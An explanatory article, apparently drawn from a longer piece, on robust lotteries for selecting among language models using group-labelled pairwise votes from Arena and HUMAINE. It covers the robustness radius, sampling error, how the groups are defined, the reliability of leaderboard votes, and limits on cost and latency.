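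The robust lottery maximises the lowest of these figures over all rivals. A small radius therefore penalises inequality, subtracting a fixed amount for each point of difference between the best-served and worst-served groups. With a larger radius, the opponent may remove all the weight from the best-served group and move on to the next. The general program handles this with extra variables for each combination of group and rival. Khalaf and colleagues show that it is still one linear program, whose size grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of groups.

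In Profile 1, with 60% and 40% as the reference weights, the radius has the following effect.

| Radius | Probability of a | Probability of f | Guarantee | Majority's lowest win rate | Minority's lowest win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 25% | 42.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.4 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 31.25% | 31.25% | 18.75% |
| 0.6 or more | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

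At a radius below 0.1 nothing changes, because the opponent cannot turn the minority into a majority. The guarantee is 50%, although 40% of users always prefer f to what they get. A larger radius helps the minority but lowers the guarantee, because the guarantee has to cover more cases. Guarantees are therefore comparable only at the same radius, and a high guarantee at a small radius may not reflect how the worst-served group fares.

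A moderate radius also doesn't remove the sudden jumps in maximal lotteries, such as the one at 50% English speakers. The next table shows the robust lottery for the same example at radius 0.2.

| Reference share of English speakers | Probabilities of Models 1, 2, 3 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 84%, 16%, 0% | 45.2% |
| 49% | 83%, 17%, 0% | 44.8% |
| 47% | 81%, 19%, 0% | 44.4% |
| 45% | 40%, 1%, 59% | 44.4% |

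The jump at 50% has gone, but there is a new one at about 46%, where Model 3 suddenly gets most of the probability. The guarantee hardly changes there, because two very different lotteries are almost equally good at that point. At radius 1, the reference shares don't matter, so errors in them cannot cause a jump, although errors in the margins still can.

### What the theorems mean for choosing models

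Khalaf and colleagues derive their definition from three requirements for scoring a lottery against a set of possible margin matrices:

- If the set contains only one matrix, the score is the lottery's lowest margin under it, as for a maximal lottery.
- If an analyst doesn't know which of two sets is the right one, the score is the lower of the two scores.
- A small change in the set changes the score only slightly.

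The worst-case margin is the only score that meets all three requirements. The second requirement reduces a set with finitely many corners to single matrices, the first gives each matrix a score, and the third extends the result to sets of any shape. But the second requirement already assumes pessimism. An analyst who thinks the two sets are equally likely might prefer to average their scores, and the theorem doesn't show that this would be a mistake.

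The other theorems describe which models a robust lottery can contain. A robust Condorcet winner is a model that beats or ties with every rival under all the allowed weights. If one exists, the lottery that always picks it is robust and has a guarantee of 50%, which mixing models cannot improve. It is the only robust lottery if the model also beats each rival outright under at least some allowed weights. For instance, with 70% English speakers and a radius of 0.15, the English share cannot fall below 55%, so Model 1 gets every request. At radius 1, a robust Condorcet winner must win or tie every pairwise vote in every group, which a buyer can check before computing a lottery.

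Model x dominates model y if it has a higher margin than y against every rival under all the allowed weights. The lottery then gives y zero probability, because moving y's probability to x would raise the lottery's margin against every rival. A model can lose to another in every group without being dominated by it. Model 2 loses to Model 1 in both languages, but it does better than Model 1 against Model 3 among Spanish speakers, which is enough for the lottery to include it. With 23 models and four groups, x would need to lead y in 92 comparisons at radius 1, so analysts will rarely be able to exclude a model this way when votes are noisy.

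Suppose a company adds older checkpoints of its model to a leaderboard, and none of them does better than the current version against any opponent under any allowed weights. Khalaf and colleagues prove that these additions don't change the other models' probabilities in a robust lottery, a property they call weak-clone invariance. If the older versions receive any probability, transferring it to the current version gives a robust lottery for the original list. The property doesn't cover a variant that improves on the original in even one group, and it shouldn't, because such a variant may help protect that group.

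However, robust lotteries lack population consistency, which means a lottery can be robust for each of two populations but not for the two combined. The paper's counterexample has three models and can be read as describing two regions and three types of user. Type X ranks the models 3-2-1 and type Y ranks them 2-3-1. Type Z prefers Model 1 to Model 3 and has no preference in the other two pairs. The first region has an unknown mix of X and Y users, and the second has an unknown mix of X and Z users.

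In each region, splitting the probability equally between Models 2 and 3 is robust, with a guarantee of 25%. If the regions merge with equal weight, the same split still guarantees only 25%, but giving one third to Model 2 and two thirds to Model 3 guarantees 33%. The merged population could still consist entirely of type X, because both regions could. But type Y can now make up at most half of it, so the lottery can guard less against type Y and give Model 3 more probability.

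A company that serves several regions should therefore compute one lottery for all of them together, even if the regional lotteries agree. If the regions share a robust lottery, the merged guarantee is at least the weighted average of the regional guarantees. But the uniqueness theorem of Brandl and colleagues, which singles out maximal lotteries partly for their population consistency, does not support robust lotteries.

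### Sampling error justifies only a small radius

One reason to choose a radius above 0 is that the observed group shares come from a sample. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for this. With K groups, n votes and an accepted failure probability δ, the radius is

√(K/n) + √((2/n) × ln(2/δ))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true shares then lie within the radius, and the regret is at most four times the radius. The regret is how far the lottery's worst margin under the true shares falls below 0. The Arena data contain 37,109 votes in four language groups. At 95% confidence, the radius is 0.0104 + 0.0141, or about 0.025, so the regret is at most 0.098, or about 5 percentage points of win rate.

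This bound is not a reason to prefer a robust lottery to a maximal one. The proof uses a lemma that changing the weights shifts a lottery's worst margin by at most the sum of the absolute changes. In the Arena data, that sum is below 0.025 with 95% probability, so an ordinary maximal lottery computed from the observed shares has a regret of at most 0.025, or about 1.2 points of win rate. This is a quarter of the bound for the robust lottery.

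The formula also treats every group's margins as exact, which is a much bigger simplification. The Chinese group has 2,565 votes for 253 pairs of models, or about ten votes per pair, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. And the formula assumes that the voters are a random sample of the users the lottery will serve, so it gives no assurance to a company whose customers differ from Arena's visitors.

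*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) treats the preferences themselves as uncertain. Its method trains one model's answers but uses the same kind of game. The opponent may change the win rate of any pair, within a total budget measured by a statistical distance, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A budget of 0.02 would let the opponent shift one pair's win rate from 50% to 60%, or four pairs' win rates from 50% to 55%. The paper suggests making the budget large enough to include every set of win rates that is statistically plausible given the votes, or letting domain experts set it.

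This version is much harder to compute because finding the exact worst case can be intractable. Ahmed and colleagues therefore solve an approximation and bound its error. In their summarisation experiments, AI judges preferred the robust model to a non-robust baseline in five of six configurations. No comparable method yet exists for lotteries over whole models when groups have few samples.

A radius of 1 is about forty times what sampling error in the Arena shares could justify. Forecasts about who will use a product can justify a radius between the two. If Polish speakers cast 13% of the votes and a company expects them to become 30% of its customers, a radius of 0.17 covers the change. Choosing a radius of 1 instead means judging that each group deserves the same protection whatever its size, and no number of votes can show whether that judgement is right.

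### Who defines the groups

A robust lottery protects only labelled groups, so the choice of labels matters as much as the radius. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected the HUMAINE votes for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* by recruiting 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Khalaf and colleagues computed their HUMAINE lotteries for ethnic and political groups, the two divisions with the smaller differences. A lottery that protects every ethnic group may still serve older users badly.

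Demographic labels may also miss important disagreements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a study in which people in five countries chose between answers that expressed different values. Opinions varied substantially within every country, so labelling people by country would hide much of the disagreement. *HumT DumT* (2025) looked at how much people want a model to sound human, using PRISM, a dataset of users' preferences and backgrounds. It found no statistically significant differences by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

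When a label is only a proxy for a group, the guarantee applies to the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) makes this point about fairness constraints in machine learning, and proposes enforcing them for every group close enough to the labelled one. The same reasoning gives a simple correction for a lottery's guarantee. Suppose an analyst uses Polish prompts as a proxy for Polish users, the two groups are the same size, and 10% of each falls outside the other. A 40% guarantee for the prompts then guarantees only 30% for the users.

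At radius 1, finer labels can give a small bloc as much influence as a large one. In the earlier election of 100 voters, blocs of 60, 15 and 25 have A, B and C as their favourites, and with no labels A gets every request. If the analyst labels the three blocs, the lottery's win rate in each bloc is lowest against that bloc's favourite, where it is half the probability of drawing that favourite. The guarantee is therefore highest, at 17%, when each model is drawn with probability one third.

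If every voter is a separate group, radius 1 gives equal probability to every model that is anyone's favourite, however many people prefer it. The proportional lottery, which follows a random user's choice, at least gives larger blocs more probability. An analyst can get anything from pure majority rule to an equal split just by choosing the group labels.

### How much a small group may cost the rest

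Looking at the worst-served group matters because average benefit can rise even when a minority is made worse off. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states this as a lemma. Suppose a change benefits the majority by some amount and harms the minority by the same amount. If the minority makes up 10% of users, the average rises by 80% of that amount. Anyone maximising the average would therefore accept the change, while anyone maximising the minimum would reject it because the worst-off group loses. The result holds for any minority smaller than half of users.

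*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) considers two types of user with completely different preferences, one making up 99% of users and the other 1%. Maximising total welfare then means serving only the 99%. Requiring that both types benefit usually lowers total welfare, and the loss tends to be largest when the groups are very unequal in size.

Robust lotteries can make this loss severe. If the factions in Profile 1 had shares of 99% and 1%, the radius-1 lottery would still be half a and half f. It would raise the lowest win rate of the 1% from 0% to 25%, but it would lower everyone else's from 50% to 25% and give them their least favourite model on half of their requests, which few people would call fair. Yet a moderate radius would do nothing for the 1%, because the opponent needs a radius above 0.49 to make them a majority. The radius therefore gives only coarse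 control over how much protection a group of a given size gets.

A similar problem arises in training models for the worst-served group. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2022) warns that a few outlier groups can make the solution overly pessimistic, for example when an algorithm has generated the groups. It suggests restricting the weights so that they cannot concentrate on a few groups, or averaging over the worst fixed fraction of groups. A radius below 1 restricts the weights in this way. An average over the worst fifth of the groups would also fit into a linear program for lotteries and be less sensitive to one group with few votes and unusual margins.

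Another objection to worst-case criteria, that a case in which every option does badly can dictate the choice, does not apply here. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that the worst-case value is not always the right benchmark, and looks at regret, the shortfall from the best achievable result. With margins, each group has its own maximal lottery, which achieves 50%, so the gap between 50% and a group's lowest win rate is already its regret.

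Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule that protects groups according to their size and needs no labels. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In Profile 1, the list a, b, c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33%. A group of 1% would be too small to make a list of three fail. The drawback is that each user has to make more comparisons as the list gets longer.

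Much of the conflict between groups comes from giving everyone the same lottery. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the lottery depend on the groups a user belongs to. Its method ensures, for every group at once, including overlapping ones, that no fixed lottery has much of an advantage over the method when averaged across the group's users. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same lottery. In the English-Spanish example, English speakers could get Model 1 and Spanish speakers an equal mix of all three, which would give both groups 50% instead of 40%. But this works only if the provider knows each user's groups when the request arrives.

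## What lotteries computed from real votes look like

Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from four public datasets of comparisons. On Arena's votes from spring and summer 2025, the maximal lottery sends every request to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divides requests among four models. On the votes used to compute it, the robust lottery does much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro for the groups that Gemini served worst. It is hard to tell how much of that gain is real, because the smallest group supplied only about ten votes per pair of models.

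### The data

The Arena release contains about 136,000 votes on 53 models, cast between 17 April and 25 July 2025. Khalaf and colleagues kept the 23 models that had been compared with each other often enough and the four most common prompt languages, which left 37,109 votes. From HUMAINE they kept 15 of 33 models and grouped the voters by ethnic group, then by political affiliation. They also used votes on 13 models cast from March to May 2025 on Search Arena, where visitors compare models that search the web. They grouped these votes by language and by what the user wanted from the search.

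| Collection and grouping | Votes in each group | Votes per pair of models, smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, language | English 26,172; Polish 4,842; Russian 3,530; Chinese 2,565 | 10 |
| HUMAINE, ethnic group | White 14,266; Black 4,134; Asian 3,359; Mixed 1,392 | 13 |
| HUMAINE, politics | Democrat 3,740; Labour 3,594; Republican 2,998; Independent 2,826 | 27 |
| Search Arena, language | English 12,849; Russian 2,604; Chinese 1,150; German 637 | 8 |
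| Search Arena, intent | Factual lookup 4,269; synthesis 3,931; recommendation 2,441; analysis 2,348 | 30 |

The fourth collection, the Open LLM Leaderboard, uses test results instead of votes. One model beats another on a test question if it answers correctly and the other doesn't. The groups are five benchmarks, from the general-knowledge test MMLU with 226,540 comparisons down to CommonsenseQA with 19,303. The collection covers older models, such as GPT-3.5 and OPT.

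For the three collections with human voters, Khalaf and colleagues smoothed the counts by adding one imaginary win to each side of every pair. This pulls win rates based on few votes towards 50%. For example, eight wins out of ten (80%) become nine out of twelve (75%).

### One model for the pooled votes, four for the languages

In the January 2026 draft by Khalaf and colleagues, the maximal lottery for Arena gives 100% to Gemini 2.5 Pro because no other model beat it on the pooled votes. At radius 1, which allows any mix of the four languages, the robust lottery gives 36.3% to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.7% to DeepSeek R1, 27.4% to an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 6.7% to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The next table shows each lottery's win rate against its toughest rival in each language.

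| Language | Share of votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Robust lottery | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 48.70% | 45.24% | −3.5 |
| Polish | 13% | 47.83% | 43.92% | −3.9 |
| Russian | 10% | 28.57% | 43.92% | +15.4 |
| Chinese | 7% | 33.33% | 43.92% | +10.6 |

The guarantee rises from 28.57% to 43.92%. Russian and Chinese prompts, which make up a sixth of the votes, gain a lot by this measure, while the rest lose a little. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the solver picks the lottery with the highest guarantee on these same votes. Three languages tie at 43.92%, which is typical of such a solution, since the solver shifts probability until raising the result for one of them would lower it for another.

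English, at 45.24%, does not limit the guarantee. Removing a constraint that doesn't bind does not change the solution of a linear program, so the same four-model lottery would have been optimal without the 26,172 English votes, using only the 10,937 votes in the other three languages.

Even most of those matter little. To determine four probabilities, the program normally needs four cases in which the lottery's win rate is exactly 43.92%. A case is one rival in one language. Each case depends on the four chosen models' win rates against that rival, so at most 16 win rates determine the percentages, and a typical one is based on 10 to 19 votes. If one Chinese voter had changed their mind about Gemini 2.5 Pro and one of these rivals, that win rate would have moved by about 8 points and the lottery's by about 3, so the decimal in "36.3%" means very little.

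The draft also gives a maximal lottery for each language on its own.

| Language | Maximal lottery from that language's votes |
|---|---|
| English | Gemini 2.5 Pro 75%, o4-mini 20%, DeepSeek R1 5% |
| Polish | o3 100% |
| Russian | DeepSeek R1 31%, Opus 4 Thinking 20%, Opus 4 16%, Llama 4 Maverick Experimental 13%, o3 11%, DeepSeek V3 6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3% |
| Chinese | Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%, Llama 4 Maverick Experimental 27%, o3 17%, Sonnet 4 9%, Qwen3 30B 2% |

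Khalaf and colleagues point out that these lists differ sharply, but small samples would produce differences like this even among voters with the same tastes. If three models are equally good and the votes between them are coin flips, the majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time (leaving ties aside), and the maximal lottery then includes all three. So the Russian lottery may include seven models as much because of the small sample (14 votes per pair) as because of Russian speakers' preferences.

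A different sample from the same voters could easily have given a different set of four models. Polish voters preferred OpenAI's o3 to every other model, yet it isn't in the four-model lottery. When Khalaf and colleagues repeated the calculation on 200 resamples of the votes and charted the average probabilities, o3 was one of the models that gained most as the radius grew, and Opus 4 wasn't among the seven models in the chart.

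### Results on held-out votes

A better test uses votes that weren't used to compute the lottery. Khalaf and colleagues fitted lotteries to 80% of the votes, measured win rates on the other 20%, and averaged over 200 samples. Their results, published only as charts, show that as the radius grows, the win rate of the worst-served groups rises and that of the best-served groups falls modestly. They report changes in the same direction across leaderboards, although the voters, models and group labels differ.

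At a larger radius, a lottery's win rate on held-out votes is also closer to its win rate on the training votes. For Arena voters as a whole, the gap falls from about 6 percentage points for the maximal lottery to about 2 at radius 1. The maximal lottery scores exactly 50% on its own training votes, so it must score about 44% on the held-out ones. Khalaf and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of stability, and it does make a robust lottery's training win rate a better predictor of its win rate on new votes. But a small gap doesn't show that a lottery is good, because a lottery chosen without looking at the votes wouldn't overfit either.

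The test set, a held-out fifth of the Arena data, also has only about 29 votes per pair of models, so a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. For Chinese prompts, it has about two votes per pair.

This matters because each figure is the lowest of many noisy win rates, so it tends to be too low. Take Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28.57% among Russian prompts. That is 2/7, which 4 wins in 14 would give, and 14 is the average number of Russian votes per pair. If the model were exactly as good as each of its 22 rivals and faced each of them 14 times, it would still win 4 or fewer against at least one of them 87% of the time. If its true win rate were 60% against every rival, this would happen about a third of the time. So the worst result in the table, which the robust lottery improves most, could be largely due to chance.

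Held-out votes don't remove this problem, and they may even make the robust lottery look better than it is. Suppose all 23 models were equally good and each pair had two held-out votes, smoothed as above. A single model would almost certainly lose both votes to at least one rival, so its lowest win rate would be 25%. An equal mix of four models would have a lowest win rate of about 34% on average, because its win rate against each rival is an average of four noisy numbers and so varies less. The mix would appear to protect users better by 9 points even though all the models were equally good.

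The charts therefore probably overstate what users gain from a larger radius. The published charts compare only different radii, so a useful control would be to split requests equally among the four models that do best on the pooled votes. If that did as well as the robust lottery on held-out votes, the benefit would come from averaging, and the separate margin matrices for each group would have added nothing.

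The Open LLM data are much less exposed to this problem. Even the smallest benchmark has half as many comparisons as all four Arena languages combined, and whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on a voter's judgment. But the benchmark questions have known answers, while robust lotteries are meant for subjective requests.

The held-out tests support the claim that spreading requests over a few strong models probably helps the worst-served groups and is unlikely to hurt them badly. The extra models were not just a quirk of the training votes. All six models in the HUMAINE chart for political groups are also among the seven in the chart for ethnic groups, though both charts draw on the same pool of votes. The evidence is much weaker on which models to include, and weaker still on what percentage of requests each should get.

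More votes would fix most of this. A standard error of 5 points requires about 100 votes per pair in each group, or roughly 101,000 evenly spread votes for 23 models and four languages. A shortlist of eight models would need only 11,200.

### The reversal rate mostly measures group sizes

Khalaf and colleagues define a model pair's reversal rate as the probability that two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes on that pair, favour different models. The highest rate on Arena is 0.467, for Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4 Thinking. A majority of the 54 English votes favoured Opus, while the Chinese, Polish and Russian groups, with 5, 17 and 10 votes, favoured Flash.

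The calculation uses only these 86 votes. The chance of drawing English once and one of the other groups once is 2 × 54 × 32 / 86², which is 0.467. This rate doesn't depend on the size of the majorities, so it would be the same whether English voters preferred Opus by 28 to 26 or by 54 to 0. Its maximum is 0.5, reached when the groups on each side have equal numbers of votes. Several pairs in the HUMAINE data reach 0.50 for political groups, which are close to equal in size.

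The written definition requires the two groups to be different, but the published figure of 0.467 includes cases where the same group is drawn twice. Excluding those cases would raise it to 0.85. Neither number measures how strongly the groups disagree.

The pair with the fourth-highest reversal rate, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.419, shows how much a few votes can change the rate. English voters preferred o4-mini, and the other three groups preferred Gemini. Gemini's lowest English win rate against any model was 48.70%, so it must have won about 56 of its 115 English comparisons with o4-mini. If two more of those votes had gone to Gemini, all four groups would have preferred it and the reversal rate would have been zero.

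Chance alone would also produce many such pairs. If two models are equally good, there is a one-in-eight chance that the English votes favor one and all three smaller groups favor the other. With 253 pairs of models, the five highest rates were bound to look dramatic. The separate rankings that Moondra and colleagues fitted to each language are better evidence that languages differ.

Language is a crude label for voters. A Russian programmer who writes prompts in English counts as an English voter, and differences between languages may come from the kinds of questions people ask in them.

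### How reliable are the votes themselves?

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out several strengths of Arena votes. The votes are blind, so a model's reputation can't sway them. A large and changing public judges the same models over many months, and many of these models are fixed versions.

But the number of votes overstates the amount of independent evidence. In the release that Khalaf and colleagues used, about 30% of the votes come from follow-up rounds in which a user continues the same conversation (LMArena, 2025). One session contained at least 118 votes. In a group with 2,565 votes, a few very active users could have a visible effect. And if a random split puts some of a session's votes in the training data and others in the test data, the test votes aren't entirely new.

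Counting follow-up rounds also changes the scores. In each of these rounds, Arena gives both models the previous winning answer as context. Scores fall for all Gemini models and rise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one version of Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini models do better when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model, so Gemini 2.5 Pro might perform better for a company that uses it throughout a conversation than it does in the pooled votes.

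Two pairs of models also almost never share a prompt, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* notes. With ten votes per pair, a model may have met one rival mostly on coding questions and another mostly on poems, and this difference in questions would appear in the margin matrix as a difference between the rivals.

#### Private testing and a model tuned to please

The companies that make the models can also influence the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million Arena battles and found that some companies tested many private variants of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which also has models on the leaderboard.

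Arena replied that any company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that the advantage is small. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive. It also planned to mark some scores as provisional until a model had collected 2,000 votes after its release. Eleven points is a small advantage, equivalent to a 51.6% win rate against an otherwise equal model, but the top ten models on Arena in September 2026 were at most 15 points apart.

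Robust lotteries are immune to weaker variants of a model, but they don't fully protect against a company picking the variant that happened to do best. That variant's lucky wins go into the margin matrix like any others, and luck has a large effect when a pair of models has ten votes in a language.

Llama 4 Maverick Experimental, which gets 27.4% of the requests in the four-model lottery, is almost certainly the version that caused a dispute in April 2025. Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which LMArena says Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. That version is also among the 23 models, but the robust lottery assigns it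 no requests.

A company following the lottery therefore couldn't have used the downloadable Maverick for a quarter of its requests and expected the same guarantee. Pairwise comparisons can't show whether the experimental version served Russian and Chinese speakers better or was just better at winning their votes.

#### Two votes that decide first place

The top of a leaderboard can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. On an older Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Changing the leader required removing 61 of 24,469 votes in Search Arena, one of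 the collections that Khalaf and colleagues used. In MT-Bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it required removing 92 of 3,355, a far larger share.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, reversed votes as well as removing them. Reversing three well-chosen votes changed the leader on the same Arena dataset. When they required the new order to hold beyond the scores' margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. The results mean that the top models are nearly tied and that someone who knows which votes to change can exploit this. They don't mean that everyday errors scramble a leaderboard, because changing votes at random barely moved the rankings.

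Maximal lotteries handle odd votes of this kind better than Bradley-Terry does. In a Bradley-Terry fit, a loss to a weak model lowers the loser's score, which changes its predicted result against every model. In a margin matrix, the same vote changes only the margin between those two models. A GPT-4 model that beats a weak rival comfortably would still beat it after one strange loss, and the lottery would not change. However, each margin is estimated only from the few votes between its two models, whereas Bradley-Terry can also use votes from other matchups.

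*The Leaderboard Lottery* suggests publishing every model that could plausibly be the best, given the sampling error. On its six benchmark tasks, these lists contained between 8 and 35 models. The four models in the Arena lottery, by contrast, are the best answer to one particular set of votes, and the models left out may be just as good.

#### Models that leave the list

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing a model that gets no probability leaves a maximal lottery maximal, because it only takes away a rival, but it may change a robust lottery, which can depend on rivals that get no probability.

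In the earlier example with English and Spanish speakers, Model 2 is in the robust lottery only as a defense against Model 3, which itself gets no probability. Without Model 3 on the leaderboard, all the probability would go to Model 1. The Arena result likewise depends on which 23 of the 53 models Khalaf and colleagues kept.

### Newer models

Newer systems have superseded all the models in these experiments. The latest Anthropic models in the Arena data are from the Claude 4 family of 2025, while Claude Fable 5 led the leaderboard in September 2026. Nobody appears to have published a robust lottery over 2026 models, so we don't know whether today's leading models would split the languages similarly, or whether one would win in every group and receive all the requests.

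The old percentages can't simply be reused for each model's successor, because the guarantee covers only the rivals in the matrix. The calculation is easy to repeat, since Khalaf and colleagues used public votes, published their code and needed only ordinary processors. But collecting new votes is expensive. Adding one model to a list of 23, with 100 votes per pair in each of four languages, would take 9,200 new comparisons.

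## Adding limits on cost, latency and the number of models

Limits on average cost or latency across all requests are easy to add to a robust lottery, because the lottery comes from a linear program and these averages are linear in its probabilities. Limits on single requests or on the number of models need other methods.

### Limits on averages

If cᵢ is the average cost of a request that model i answers, the lottery's average cost is the sum of pᵢcᵢ over all models. A budget of B therefore adds just one constraint to the program:

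- p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₘcₘ ≤ B

Khalaf and colleagues note that the program can also include limits on latency and a minimum score on an outside benchmark. For a benchmark, scores replace costs and the inequality is reversed. The minimum applies to the average score, so a strong model can make up for a weak one. A company that wants every model to reach the minimum can remove those that don't before it computes the lottery.

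Companies often promise that, say, 95% of answers will arrive within ten seconds, which means that at most 5% may take longer. This limit is easier to apply to the share of slow answers than to the 95th percentile, because a mix's slow share is the weighted average of the models' slow shares, while its 95th percentile is not generally the average of their percentiles. Suppose 2% of model A's answers and 20% of model B's are too slow. If B gets a share q of the requests and A gets the rest, the slow share is 2% + 18% × q, so B can get at most one sixth of the requests.

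A budget also weakens the guarantee. A model may be too expensive for the lottery but still available to the opponent, so even a maximal lottery can fall below its usual 50% on the pooled votes. Giving the opponent the same budget would restore the 50% guarantee, but only against other lotteries within that budget. A company whose competitors can use expensive models should let the opponent pick those models too.

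### Tracing the guarantee against cost

To see how the guarantee depends on the budget, an analyst can solve the program at several budgets and plot the results. The curve never falls, because a larger budget only adds options. It also never gets steeper. If one lottery costs 1 dollar and another costs 3 dollars, splitting requests equally between them costs 2 dollars, and the win rate against every rival in every group is the average of their win rates. The guarantee at 2 dollars is therefore at least the average of the other two.

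Khalaf and colleagues drew two of these curves for the 23 Arena models. One shows robust lotteries at radius 1, with prompt languages as the groups, and the other shows maximal lotteries under the same budgets. Each lottery is scored by its lowest win rate in any language. Robust lotteries score substantially higher across the range of budgets.

Robust lotteries maximise this score, so only the size of the gap is informative, and that size is uncertain because the samples for some languages are small.

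### What the four-model lottery costs

The robust lottery without a budget divides requests among four models. For each model, the next table shows its probability multiplied by its input price, both taken from the January draft by Khalaf and colleagues. Suppliers charge per million tokens, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Model | Probability | Price per million input tokens | Contribution to average cost |
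|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.3% | $1.25 | $0.45 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.7% | $0.28 | $0.08 |
| Llama 4 Maverick Experimental | 27.4% | $0.24 | $0.07 |
| Opus 4 | 6.7% | $15.00 | $1.01 |
| Total | 100% (rounded) | | $1.61 |

Sending every request to Gemini 2.5 Pro would cost 1.25 dollars, so the lottery is 29% more expensive. Opus 4 answers one request in fifteen but accounts for over 60% of the lottery's cost.

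A company could keep most of the lottery's protection for much less money. Moving one percentage point of probability from one model to another can't lower the lottery's win rate against any rival by more than one point. This sets a minimum for the guaranteed win rate when some or all of Opus 4's share goes to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Lottery | Cost per million input tokens | Guarantee on the votes used to compute it |
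|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | $1.25 | 28.6% |
| Robust lottery | $1.61 | 43.9% |
| Opus 4 reduced to 4.1% | $1.25 | at least 41.3% |
| Opus 4 removed | $0.69 | at least 37.2% |

Without Opus 4, the lottery costs 45% less than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone and still has a higher guarantee on these votes. Including Opus 4 raises the cost by 92 cents per million tokens and the guarantee by at most 6.7 points.

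Suppliers also charge for output, usually at a higher rate than for input, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4 dollars per million input tokens and 20 dollars per million output tokens, including reasoning tokens. At those prices, a request with 500 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs 2.2 cents, and the input accounts for less than a tenth of that.

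Two models with the same prices can also cost different amounts to run. Gemini 4 Argon has the same rates as Carbon, but Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning tokens on complex tasks, which raises the cost and the delay. A company should therefore measure each model's average cost per request on the company's own traffic and use those averages in the program. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning model, so the lottery's actual cost could differ substantially from the figure in the table.

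The actual bill will also vary around the average, because a few expensive requests account for most of the cost. If all requests had the same length and the company drew a model independently for each, the standard error of the average cost would be about 22% over 100 requests and about 2% over 10,000. A small company could avoid this variation by sending exactly 67 of every 1,000 requests to Opus 4, in random order.

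### Mixing two models to fit a budget

A budget can make mixing models worthwhile even when all users agree about quality. Suppose one model scores 60 on a test and costs 1 dollar, while another scores 80 and costs 5 dollars. Sending 75% of requests to the first and 25% to the second gives an average score of 65 at an average cost of 2 dollars. This beats a single model that scores 62 for 2 dollars.

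*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for systems that choose among models, calls this strategy the Zero router. The router plots each model's quality against its cost, draws straight lines between the models, and keeps the highest line at each cost, leaving out any stretch where paying more would lower quality. Mathematicians call the result a non-decreasing convex hull. For any budget, the best mix needs at most two models, the ones at either end of the line that the budget falls on.

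The Zero router ignores the request, so Hu, Bieker and colleagues use it as a minimum standard for routers that take the request into account. In their main tests, with 11 models from 2023 and early 2024, none of the trained routers did significantly better overall than the Zero router. A random mix is therefore a strong baseline, at least against simple routers on those benchmarks.

But the average score doesn't show that three quarters of the requests in the example go to the model that scores 60, which is worse than the single model that scores 62. The mix is better only if a few much better answers make up for many slightly worse ones.

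The Zero router and a robust lottery mix models for different reasons. Without a budget, the Zero router picks the model with the highest score, and it never uses a model that costs more and scores lower than another. It would therefore never use Opus 4 on a test where Gemini 2.5 Pro scores higher, because Opus 4 costs twelve times as much. The robust lottery includes Opus 4 because Opus 4 does well in the comparisons that limit the lottery's guarantee.

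### Choosing a point on the curve

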